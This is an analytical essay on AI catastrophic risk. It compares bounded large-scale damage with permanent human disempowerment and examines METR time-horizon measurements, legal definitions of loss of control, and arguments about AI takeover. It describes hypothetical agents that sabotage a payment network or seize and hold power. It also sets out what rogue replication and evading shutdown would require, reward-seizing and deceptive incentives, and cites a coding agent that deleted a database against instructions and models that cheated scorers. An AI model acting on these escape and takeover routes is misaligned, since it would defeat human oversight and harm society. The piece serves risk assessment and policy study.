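# One-off large damage and lasting human disempowerment: how much autonomy each requires of an AI system

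## Two kinds of catastrophe and the measure used to rule them out

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue a goal by acting on a computer, for example by running code, sending messages or logging into other machines. Developers and independent evaluators test these agents to find out whether they could cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one. One argument that a given model could not do so is that a catastrophe would require a long task, and the model can complete only short ones. The strength of this argument depends heavily on the kind of catastrophe. Two hypothetical cases illustrate the range.

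Suppose an AI agent gets into the network that clears a country's card payments. In one afternoon it corrupts the routing software and the backups. By evening engineers have found it and switched it off. Shops cannot take cards for five days, banks spend the next eight months working out who owes what, and some small firms never reopen.

Now suppose that a large group of AI agents runs the freight, power dispatch and most of the administration of many countries, and that the agents cooperate to stay in control. When officials revoke their credentials, the agents obtain new ones, and when a court orders a data centre to close, copies of the agents start up in another. People go on living, some of them comfortably, but they can never remove the agents from power, whether by vote, order or engineering.

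The payment outage is an example of *one-off large damage*, which is harm of at least national scale caused by one bounded operation, however long its effects last. An operation is bounded if it ends and the agent then has nothing left to do. The rule of the agents is an example of *lasting disempowerment*, which is humanity's permanent loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether people survive or go extinct. Laws, company policies and research papers define these categories differently, but these definitions are enough to state the problem.

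A single event could meet both definitions, because one-off large damage is a way of causing harm and lasting disempowerment is a resulting state of the world. For example, an agent that released a pathogen able to kill everyone would have carried out one bounded operation and also permanently ended human control. Whether such an event is feasible should be judged on evidence, not by how the terms are defined.

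The two invented cases differ most visibly in how much autonomy they involve. The agent in the payment network finished before anyone had organised against it. The agents in power had to keep pursuing one aim through many steps and setbacks while people tried to stop them. We call this *sustained adaptive action*. Two conclusions suggested by these cases need checking. The first is that only lasting disempowerment requires sustained adaptive action, and the second is that a model incapable of such action therefore can't cause lasting disempowerment.

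### How long the AI acts, how long the harm lasts, how long recovery takes

Calling a catastrophe "long" or "short" conflates three durations. In the payment case, the agent acts for an afternoon, the harm to shoppers lasts five days, and recovery takes eight months. Any of these can be longer than the others. If an agent skimmed small sums from bank accounts for three years, for example, the bank might still put everything right in a week.

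The definition of lasting disempowerment fixes two of the durations, since the loss is permanent and recovery never comes, but it leaves open how long the AI has to act. The loss might be permanent because agents keep defending their position year after year, or because someone or something once took an action that nobody can undo. A permanent effect therefore doesn't imply that the AI must keep acting forever. Similarly, an operation that lasts only a few hours can still cause large one-off damage.

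None of these durations is the one that evaluators measure.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores gave little idea of what a model could do in the real world.

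According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked. There are over a hundred tasks, all self-contained, and a program can score them.

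The models then try the same tasks. METR connects each model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and keeps it going from one step to the next, and runs it six times on each task. *METR Time Horizons*, an account of the same method by the research institute Epoch AI, reports around eight runs per task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting the scoring program, and rescore the clear cases as failures.

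METR now has a success rate for each task and a human time to set it against. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In symbols,

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for a task, *p* is the model's predicted chance of success, *H* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls away. When *t* equals *H* the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

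A model will sometimes complete tasks well beyond its 50% horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR found a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve, which predicts a success rate of a little under 30% on an eight-hour task, about three times the 50% horizon.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR looked at how an agent running GPT-5, with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a second try helps only with that last group.

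Time horizons are measured in human working hours, and METR says they are not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and need to look up less. The hypothetical agent's afternoon in the payment network might therefore contain work that would take a skilled person a week, so it would be wrong to compare "one afternoon" with a 12-hour horizon and conclude that the attack was a short task.

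An agent that has been running for a month has not necessarily done a month-long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each do one. A task is long in METR's sense when the later steps depend on what the worker learned in the earlier ones. METR's standard example is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

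### Current readings

The 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It also reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

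After that, the models began to exceed the range the test could measure. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had nearly exhausted the test. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR more often had to guess how long those would take a human.

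On 8 May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that month that METR had estimated the model's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours". In June, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said its horizon figures for that model were not robust. In September, METR (2026) drew on five difficult tasks for Claude Opus 5.5, including a constrained version of a machine-learning speed competition and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

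METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 and reported evaluations of the skills that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a digest of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but judgement lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

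Even where the scale works, the absolute numbers are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR takes as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

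A larger doubt is whether the benchmark results hold for work outside the test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. In October they succeeded at 46% of tasks that take a human two to four hours and 35% of tasks that take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. These figures suggest that the 50% horizon for real research work at OpenAI is roughly two hours, far below the benchmark results. The gap looks wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. He notes that METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours.

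Other evidence points the other way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents finish versions that would take people weeks. Progress on such work is easy to verify. METR found agents significantly weaker on challenges that called for strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

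It seems best to think of a model as having a different time horizon for each kind of work. METR expects these horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. The headline figure comes from tidy software problems in which nobody is trying to stop the model, so it is a proxy when used to estimate catastrophic risk.

### The argument from a short horizon to safety

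*Horizon-based reassurance* is the argument that a model cannot cause a given catastrophe because the catastrophe requires longer tasks than the model can complete. Set out in steps, it goes:

1. Bringing about the catastrophe requires the completion of a task of length *T*.
2. The model's time horizon *H* is well below *T*.
3. So the model cannot bring about the catastrophe.

METR made this kind of argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It put an upper bound of 20 hours on what the time horizon might reach within six months, and judged that the dangers in question required more than that. With many qualifications, it concluded that the risk was very low, which is weaker than saying that a catastrophe cannot happen. The premises don't support the stronger claim, because the chance of success shrinks as tasks get longer but never reaches zero. Still, if a catastrophe required months of connected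 expert work, and a model failed at nearly everything that took longer than a morning, that would be a good reason to worry less about the model.

How much less depends on four assumptions, and the argument usually leaves them unstated.

It assumes that *T* is known. METR can pay people to write a program and time them. But nobody has timed a skilled person bringing down a national payment network, and nobody has ever taken control of the future away from humanity, so *T* for these outcomes is an estimate that isn't based on timed attempts. Overestimating *T* can quickly use up a safety margin. If horizons double every four months, the faster of the two rates METR gave alongside its measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an eightfold overestimate would make the predicted date for reaching *T* a year too late.

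It also assumes that one system does all the work. A person might plan an attack and give the agent only the parts it does well, or several agents might divide the job. Under METR's rule about the thousand mathematics problems, an operation that splits cleanly into independent pieces is only as long as its longest piece, regardless of the total hours. A time horizon doesn't measure how far a real attack or seizure of power would split in this way.

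A horizon measures how often a model completes a whole task in one run. The argument relies on the assumption that a failed run ends the danger. That is reasonable if the first mistake alerts the defenders and they shut the agent down for good, but much less so if the agent can fail to get into the payment network, go unnoticed, and try again the next day. Setbacks within a long campaign raise the same issue, because a plan with room for repair can still succeed after errors that would ruin a plan in which every step must work.

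Finally, each kind of catastrophe needs its own *T*, though the argument is often put as if there were only one. Showing that a model falls far short of the work needed to hold power against determined opposition does not rule out damage to the payment network, where the task may be much shorter. And if a bounded operation could cause lasting disempowerment by itself, the *T* for that outcome would be the length of the shortest such operation, which might be much shorter than a campaign to seize and keep power.

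## How laws, companies and researchers define each outcome

Anyone who argues that an AI system can't cause a catastrophe because it can only act autonomously for short periods has to say which catastrophe they mean. Legislators, companies and researchers have written definitions that could be used here, though they wrote most of them for other purposes, such as deciding what a developer must publish. The definitions differ on how much harm is required, whether a single event must cause it, and whether it must be irreversible. None requires the AI to act for a minimum length of time.

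### Harm thresholds in law and company policy

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from "a single incident", and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

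- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold changed while the bill was in the legislature. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version that set it at more than 100 people. The threshold determines which risks a developer must assess and write about, but it is a poor guide to where catastrophe begins, because catastrophes don't change in kind between 50 and 100 casualties. CalMatters (2025), a California news site, reports that some critics find the definition too narrow because it leaves out environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination.

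New York's RAISE Act is unlikely to add a very different standard. CalMatters cited a report in City & State New York that the state would substantially rewrite the law in 2026, largely to match California's language.

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold. It uses its Preparedness Framework to decide what safeguards a model needs, and the April 2025 version defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The dollar figure is at least a hundred times California's. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI used a threshold of a trillion dollars.

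The invented agent that corrupts a national payment network has carried out a cyberattack, so its conduct fits SB 53's definition if nobody was overseeing it. It is less clear whether the damage does. The Act counts damage to property, "tangible or intangible", which would seem to include wrecked software and lost records, but five days of missed sales may not count as property. OpenAI measures economic damage, so missed sales count, but its threshold is a couple of hundred times California's.

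The agents that govern many countries and can't be removed fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk much less well. They do evade human control, but the law counts that as a way of causing harm, not as a harm itself. If people live comfortably under the agents, with nobody hurt and no property lost, the permanent end of human self-government would fall below both SB 53's threshold and OpenAI's. If the agents gathered their power over several years, it would also be hard to call the takeover a single incident. A developer could therefore show convincingly that a model poses no catastrophic risk under California's definition and still leave open whether it could contribute to lasting disempowerment.

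### When people have lost control

SB 53 also uses the phrase "loss of control" but doesn't define it. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes a death or bodily injury, even just a broken arm, the developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Because the bar for harm is so low, whether an incident must be reported depends mostly on what counts as losing control.

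*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception and evasion in AI models, collects many definitions of loss of control. The definitions differ on how capable the AI has to be, with some researchers requiring superintelligence and others only a "sufficiently capable machine". They also differ on whether people must lose control or only oversight, and whether they can get it back.

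The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models has one of the broadest definitions of loss of control. It covers the risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if nobody is hurt and the loss is temporary. However, the Code classifies loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a "significant impact on the Union market" and be able to spread at scale. The Code gives no figure for what counts as significant.

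The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, uses a narrower definition. The 2025 edition defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". This was ambiguous, because a path can be unclear and still exist. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". This includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly, so even this definition covers far more than lasting disempowerment.

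The same incident can count as loss of control under one definition but not another. In 2025 a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database despite instructions not to change anything. Read literally, the EU Code covers this incident, because the people in charge couldn't reliably direct the system. So does the definition in a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. The incident was not loss of control under either edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, because people easily regained control. It also would not have been reportable as loss of control in California, because nobody was injured.

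Stix and colleagues think the literal reading of the EU Code is wrong. They found no detailed scenario in the research literature with consequences as small as a deleted database, and they doubt that such an incident could have a significant impact on the EU market. The market argument is stronger because it relies on the Code's own conditions, whereas the scenarios researchers choose to write are weak evidence of what its drafters meant.

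Stix and colleagues describe CyberChain Reaction, a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux. An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People take the systems offline while the AI resists removal, and the recovery is slow but successful. This is loss of control under both the EU Code and the *International AI Safety Report*, even though the AI, which keeps acting against opposition, achieves nothing permanent.

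| Definition | Harm required | From one event? | Must it be irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property | Yes | No |
| SB 53, reportable loss of control | One death or injury | Not specified | No |
| OpenAI, severe harm (April 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | No |
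| EU Code, loss of control | Significant impact on the EU market; no figure | Not specified | No |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | None stated | Not specified | No clear path back |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | None stated | Not specified | Recovery extremely costly or impossible |

Only California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single event, and no definition in the table requires permanence. Bengio and colleagues add that loss-of-control scenarios would probably require AI systems to operate autonomously over extended periods. This is a prediction about how people would lose control, and their definition does not depend on it.

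Other companies' policies tend to describe what a model might do without measuring the resulting harm. In a brief survey, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta looks for failures in its ability to understand and oversee its systems, and Google DeepMind looks for models that could undermine human control. xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. Any of these warning signs could appear without anyone being hurt.

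### Apollo's scale of severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues propose two dimensions for describing degrees of loss of control. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI from doing more damage and halting the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall. Persistence leaves out recovery time, which would be like standing the fallen dominoes up again. In the payment case, persistence would cover the afternoon of the attack and the five days without cards, but not the eight months of sorting out debts.

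They distinguish three degrees on these two dimensions. *Deviation* is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain, such as the deleted database. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. "Bounded" here describes the damage, not how long the AI operated. The CyberChain Reaction scenario is Bounded even though its AI resists removal.

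To find out which degree researchers usually have in mind, the team reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. It looked for passages that either described in detail how events led to an outcome or argued in detail that an AI system could cause one. It then checked each scenario against the definitions in the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities. It kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one definition.

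As a last filter, the team kept only scenarios whose economic impact it could estimate, either by matching the outcome to an existing estimate or by making a rough calculation. Twelve scenarios passed. Four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and large-scale manipulation of people.

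The team converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

A cost of $1 scores 0 and one of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in cost adds just under 7 points, and an event costing about $23 million scores 50.

The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. It comes from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided what makes an event national in scale. Their threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion in losses, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million, so Stix and colleagues chose a high threshold of those available. On the same scale,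 California's $1 billion would score 61 and OpenAI's hundreds of billions about 75 to 81.

All 12 scenarios are well above the boundary. The least costly, at about $30 billion, scores 71. Eight are Bounded, and the four extinction scenarios are Strict. Stix and colleagues conclude from this that research on loss of control is mostly about damage that people could eventually contain.

The plot of these scenarios can't show how severity relates to persistence, although those are its two axes. Stix and colleagues found it too hard to estimate the cost of persistence separately, so they used the same cost estimate for both. Each of the 12 scenarios therefore has identical scores on the two axes and lies on a diagonal line. They disclose this and say that severity and persistence are "quasi-equivalent" for the scenarios they plotted. That may be true, but the plot is no evidence for it, because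 this method would put any scenario on the diagonal.

They use cost because, they argue, harm that takes longer to stop costs more, and they cite research on blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises. This is reasonable for any one kind of event, since a week without power in Chicago will cost more than a day without it. But cost may not rank different events by how long they last. A day without power across the whole United States could easily cost more than a week without it in one small town.

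Severity and persistence are most likely to differ in cases of one-off large damage and lasting disempowerment. If persistence were scored by cost, the payment outage would score 71 if it cost $30 billion, although engineers switched the agent off the same evening. An agent that skimmed $20 million from bank accounts over three years while evading every attempt to remove it would score about 50. Agents that govern the world and can never be stopped would get a low score if the economy kept growing under them. Cost therefore ranks the three cases in the reverse order of their persistence.

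The selection of scenarios is also a problem. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature", but excluding scenarios without a cost estimate would probably have removed most of it anyway. Economists have methods for pricing a pandemic and can price extinction by counting everything as lost, but the permanent loss of self-government by people who are otherwise well has no obvious price. The 28 scenarios that the team couldn't cost may therefore differ systematically from the 12 it could. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is so easy to calculate.

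The plot includes a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. In its abstract, reposted in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong 2024), Dung argues that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100, and he gives extinction as one example of such an outcome. In Apollo's taxonomy, however, extinction is the main example of Strict loss of control, and no plotted scenario shows people surviving without power. The taxonomy could include such a scenario, since Stix and colleagues describe existential catastrophe as the point at which humanity absolutely loses control over its future.

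The three degrees are still useful terms, particularly for distinguishing a deleted database from a crippled port. But the finding that most concrete scenarios are Bounded is little evidence of how common or plausible lasting disempowerment is, and no evidence of how long an AI would have to act to cause it.

### What disempowered people have lost

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales asks what it would mean for humanity to lose power. He starts from two ordinary senses of "power". Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, while power to do things is the ability to carry out a broad range of actions, such as feeding a family or building a bridge. From these he develops three forms of disempowerment.

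*Domination* is being subject to illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over the players, but they agreed to it and it serves their interests, so the coach doesn't dominate them. In one sense of the term, AI systems that could direct people's lives without regard for their interests would dominate those people even if the systems never used that power.

*Incapacitation* is the loss of people's power to build decent lives for themselves: to get food and shelter, form relationships and do things they find meaningful. It can be temporary. The five-day payment network outage would count if it left shops with no way to sell food.

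*Disenfranchisement* means that humanity as a whole loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. If a dictator used AI to rule the world, nearly everyone would be powerless, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense because a human would still be shaping civilisation.

Only domination requires, by definition, that an AI hold power over people. Bales distinguishes this kind of power, which comes at someone else's expense, from power to do things, which may not. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may grow rich and powerful while leaving everybody else more capable than before. Bales points out that a common argument confuses the two when it concludes that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal, and those are power to do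 things.

AI systems could still incapacitate or disenfranchise humans by gaining resources, even if they never gave a human an order. They might take so much land and energy that people couldn't support themselves, or couldn't sustain a civilisation worth shaping. Bales also imagines humans keeping the Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. People on Earth could live well and govern themselves, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation became. He leaves open whether that counts as disempowerment.

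All of this assumes that AI systems will seek power and get it, and Bales is doubtful about the more extreme versions. He argues that AI systems would take nearly everything only if at least some of them had goals broad enough that more resources were always better. Dominating people to exploit their labour or remove a threat would make sense only if the systems were strong enough to control people but weak enough that people were still useful or dangerous to them. Even then, trade might serve the systems better than force, which invites retaliation. He considers the existing arguments for radical disempowerment speculative and the matter unsettled.

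None of the three forms has to be permanent. Bales mentions that a system might dominate people while they were still a threat and leave them alone once it had become too powerful for them to threaten. Lasting disempowerment is closest to permanent disenfranchisement. Bales usually describes disenfranchisement as AI systems taking over the role of shaping civilisation, but people are disenfranchised when they lose their influence, whoever or whatever has it now. He notes that extinction would plausibly disenfranchise humanity as well, and it would leave nobody for an AI to hold power over.

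## The argument that lasting control requires sustained action

None of these definitions specifies how long an AI must act, but there is a practical reason to think that lasting disempowerment would take sustained adaptive action. People who lose control of their future will usually try to get it back, and an AI that aims to keep control has to defeat each attempt, which the agent in the payment network does not have to do.

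The argument has four steps:

1. An operation that causes one-off large damage succeeds once it has done the damage. Stopping the agent afterwards doesn't undo the harm.
2. An AI that takes control from people leaves opponents behind, who can work out what went wrong, regroup and try again.
3. The loss of control is permanent only if all of these attempts fail.
4. So the AI must go on defeating new attempts for as long as anyone can make them.

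An attacker on a computer network needs to succeed only once, so the defenders have to stop every attempt. This favours the agent in the payment case. After a takeover, however, the AI is the defender, and its opponents need only one success. That success would have to be large, since recapturing a single data centre wouldn't free a country whose power supply the agents still ran.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, contrasts the passive damage from a plane crash or reactor meltdown with the damage from agents that seek power. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't act to prevent the clean-up. Power-seeking agents would try to defeat the people containing them, and might be more intelligent than those people. Carlsmith's six-premise argument for existential risk puts large damage and permanent disempowerment in separate premises. The fourth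 premise is that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. He thinks people would probably contain harm from systems that don't seek power before it got that far, because those systems wouldn't resist.

The argument that lasting control requires sustained action is a good reason to fear power-seeking agents more than malfunctioning ones. It is weaker evidence that only power-seeking agents could disempower humanity, because it assumes that people remain able and willing to intervene. That assumption would fail if a single act ended all opposition, or if people gradually handed over decisions and nobody tried to reverse the process. Where people do resist, the AI would have to take control, defend it against organised opposition,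 and hold it afterwards.

### Acquiring resources and evading shutdown

The best-known description of what an AI would need to survive against opposition is METR's account of *rogue replication*, in which an AI system acquires and maintains the resources it needs to run independently of humans, and evades shutdown. Rogue replication is smaller in scale than a takeover, but METR treats it as one of two precursors to a significant risk of takeover. The other is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster.

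The resources are mainly computing power and the money to pay for it. Suppose a copy of a model gets onto a rented server. Acquiring that first machine is a one-time task, but to keep running, the agent needs either a steady income to cover the monthly rent or a steady supply of stolen computing power. It also has to replace machines that break down and accounts that providers close.

Evading shutdown is the most open-ended requirement because it depends on what other people do. A fraud team that closes one account will look for others with the same payment details, and a method that worked one month may fail the next. The model may need to be copied out of its developer's computers only once, but the system has to keep paying bills, making repairs and hiding for as long as it runs.

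In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that agents developed over the following six months were unlikely to manage rogue replication. It expected that avoiding the police and fraud investigators would take "significant robustness and reliability at much more complex operations". METR also noted that some agents able to solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. It did not estimate how long a task rogue replication is, beyond saying that a 20-hour horizon falls short.

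An AI population could also meet all of METR's requirements without taking power from anybody. It might rent servers and evade investigators for years while governments carried on as before. A takeover could also begin without replication. METR noted that AI systems might contribute to one by sabotaging the work of AI developers. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. If it stayed hidden on its developer's own computers, it wouldn't need an income, because the developer would pay for its electricity and hardware, but it would still have to evade detection every day.

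### Why agents that plan far ahead might seek control

Trying to rule goes far beyond surviving on stolen computers. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, explains why some agents might attempt it. The article focuses on *long-term planning agents*, especially those that plan over a long time horizon far more effectively than humans do.

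Cohen and colleagues take their main example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a reward. Suppose a developer gives an advanced agent the objective of maximising its reward and at some point withholds the reward. The agent could earn more if nobody were able to withhold it, so it has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control.

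An agent's incentive to seize control of its reward depends on how far into the future its objective extends. An agent whose objective covers only this afternoon's reward gains nothing from a six-month effort to seize control, but six months is a short time for an agent whose objective covers the next century. The agent with the longer objective would also have a reason to stay in control, because people who regained control could withhold the reward again.

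Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests would reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. *Position* (2025) also proposes regulating agents by how they act over time, specifically by the sequences of actions they take autonomously.

The argument is about motive, and it applies only to agents that pursue distant goals. Training a model with rewards doesn't guarantee that the finished model will try to maximise reward for the rest of its existence. The argument also doesn't concern METR's time horizon, a similar-sounding term for the length of tasks an agent can complete. An agent could aim to control its reward for a hundred years but be unable to debug a program that takes a person a day, while another could finish month-long engineering projects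 without pursuing any goal beyond them.

### Whether people with short-term AI could hold out

An agent with the motive to take control still has to beat people who have AI of their own. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, think that having this AI would make a large difference. They distinguish AI with short-term goals from AI with long-term ones. An AI with short-term goals produces something that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. An AI with long-term goals is more like a chief executive or a head of government, whose strategy nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. Taking over the world is a long-term goal in this sense. It might involve setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

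People often picture a loss of control as a battle between humans and AI. Barak and Edelman reply that the humans would be using AI too. They compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other staffed entirely by AI. For AI to take control, they argue, two hypotheses must be true:

- There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
- In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

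They are willing to grant the first claim. If the second is false, countries and companies can restrict themselves to short-term AI without a severe disadvantage, and a long-term AI will face opponents who are nearly as well equipped.

Barak and Edelman doubt the second hypothesis mainly because they think intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. Sophisticated weather models are much better than simple ones a few days ahead, but their errors grow over longer periods until they do no better than a simple average. Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are similarly unpredictable, and that superior reasoning therefore helps an engineer more than a leader.

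The evidence cited is Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. The argument is that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

The Swedish figures can't show this. They describe who becomes a leader, which depends on ambition, charm and family as well as ability. They also cover only human abilities, which don't include reading every document in a company overnight. As one reader commented under the essay, an AI needs only one strategy that works, so doubt about whether a strategy would work counts against the defenders.

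Barak and Edelman's argument about training has also become less convincing. In reinforcement learning, a system rewarded only after a long series of actions may hit a dead end at any of them, so its chance of getting a useful signal can fall exponentially with the number of steps. They called this a fundamental obstacle. However, the time horizons METR measures have since grown to many hours of human work, at least on tasks a program can score. The obstacle may be more serious for goals that take years to score, such as governing a country well enough to stay in power.

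The argument from unpredictability also weakens the claim that a takeover requires long plans. If nobody can see far ahead, a ten-year strategy is of little use to either side. The side that responds better to each week's events then wins, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest over such short periods. An AI in power might not need a long-term plan, because it could deal with strikes and court orders as they arose.

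Barak and Edelman suggest that people could use short-term AI to help write software with mathematical proofs of its security, making critical systems much harder to hack. This is perhaps the best part of their case, since it doesn't depend on who is the better strategist, but it requires people to have AI that works for them. In the hypothetical takeover, the agents that run freight and power dispatch are cooperating to stay in control, so most of the short-term AI that people would use to resist is already working against them.

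The history of chess gives a reason to doubt that a human partner will remain useful as AI improves. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since the much stronger program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would add nothing. They could fairly reply that winning a chess game is a short-term goal and that politics is different, though how different is an open question.

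### What holding power indefinitely would demand

An AI regime that won power would have to keep acting to hold it permanently. If it had a constant 1% chance of losing power each year, its chance of lasting a century would be about 37%, and over a long enough period it would almost certainly fall. To hold power indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing that yearly risk towards zero by disarming opponents, preventing new ones from arising, and making sure that its own upgrades and successors didn't turn against it.

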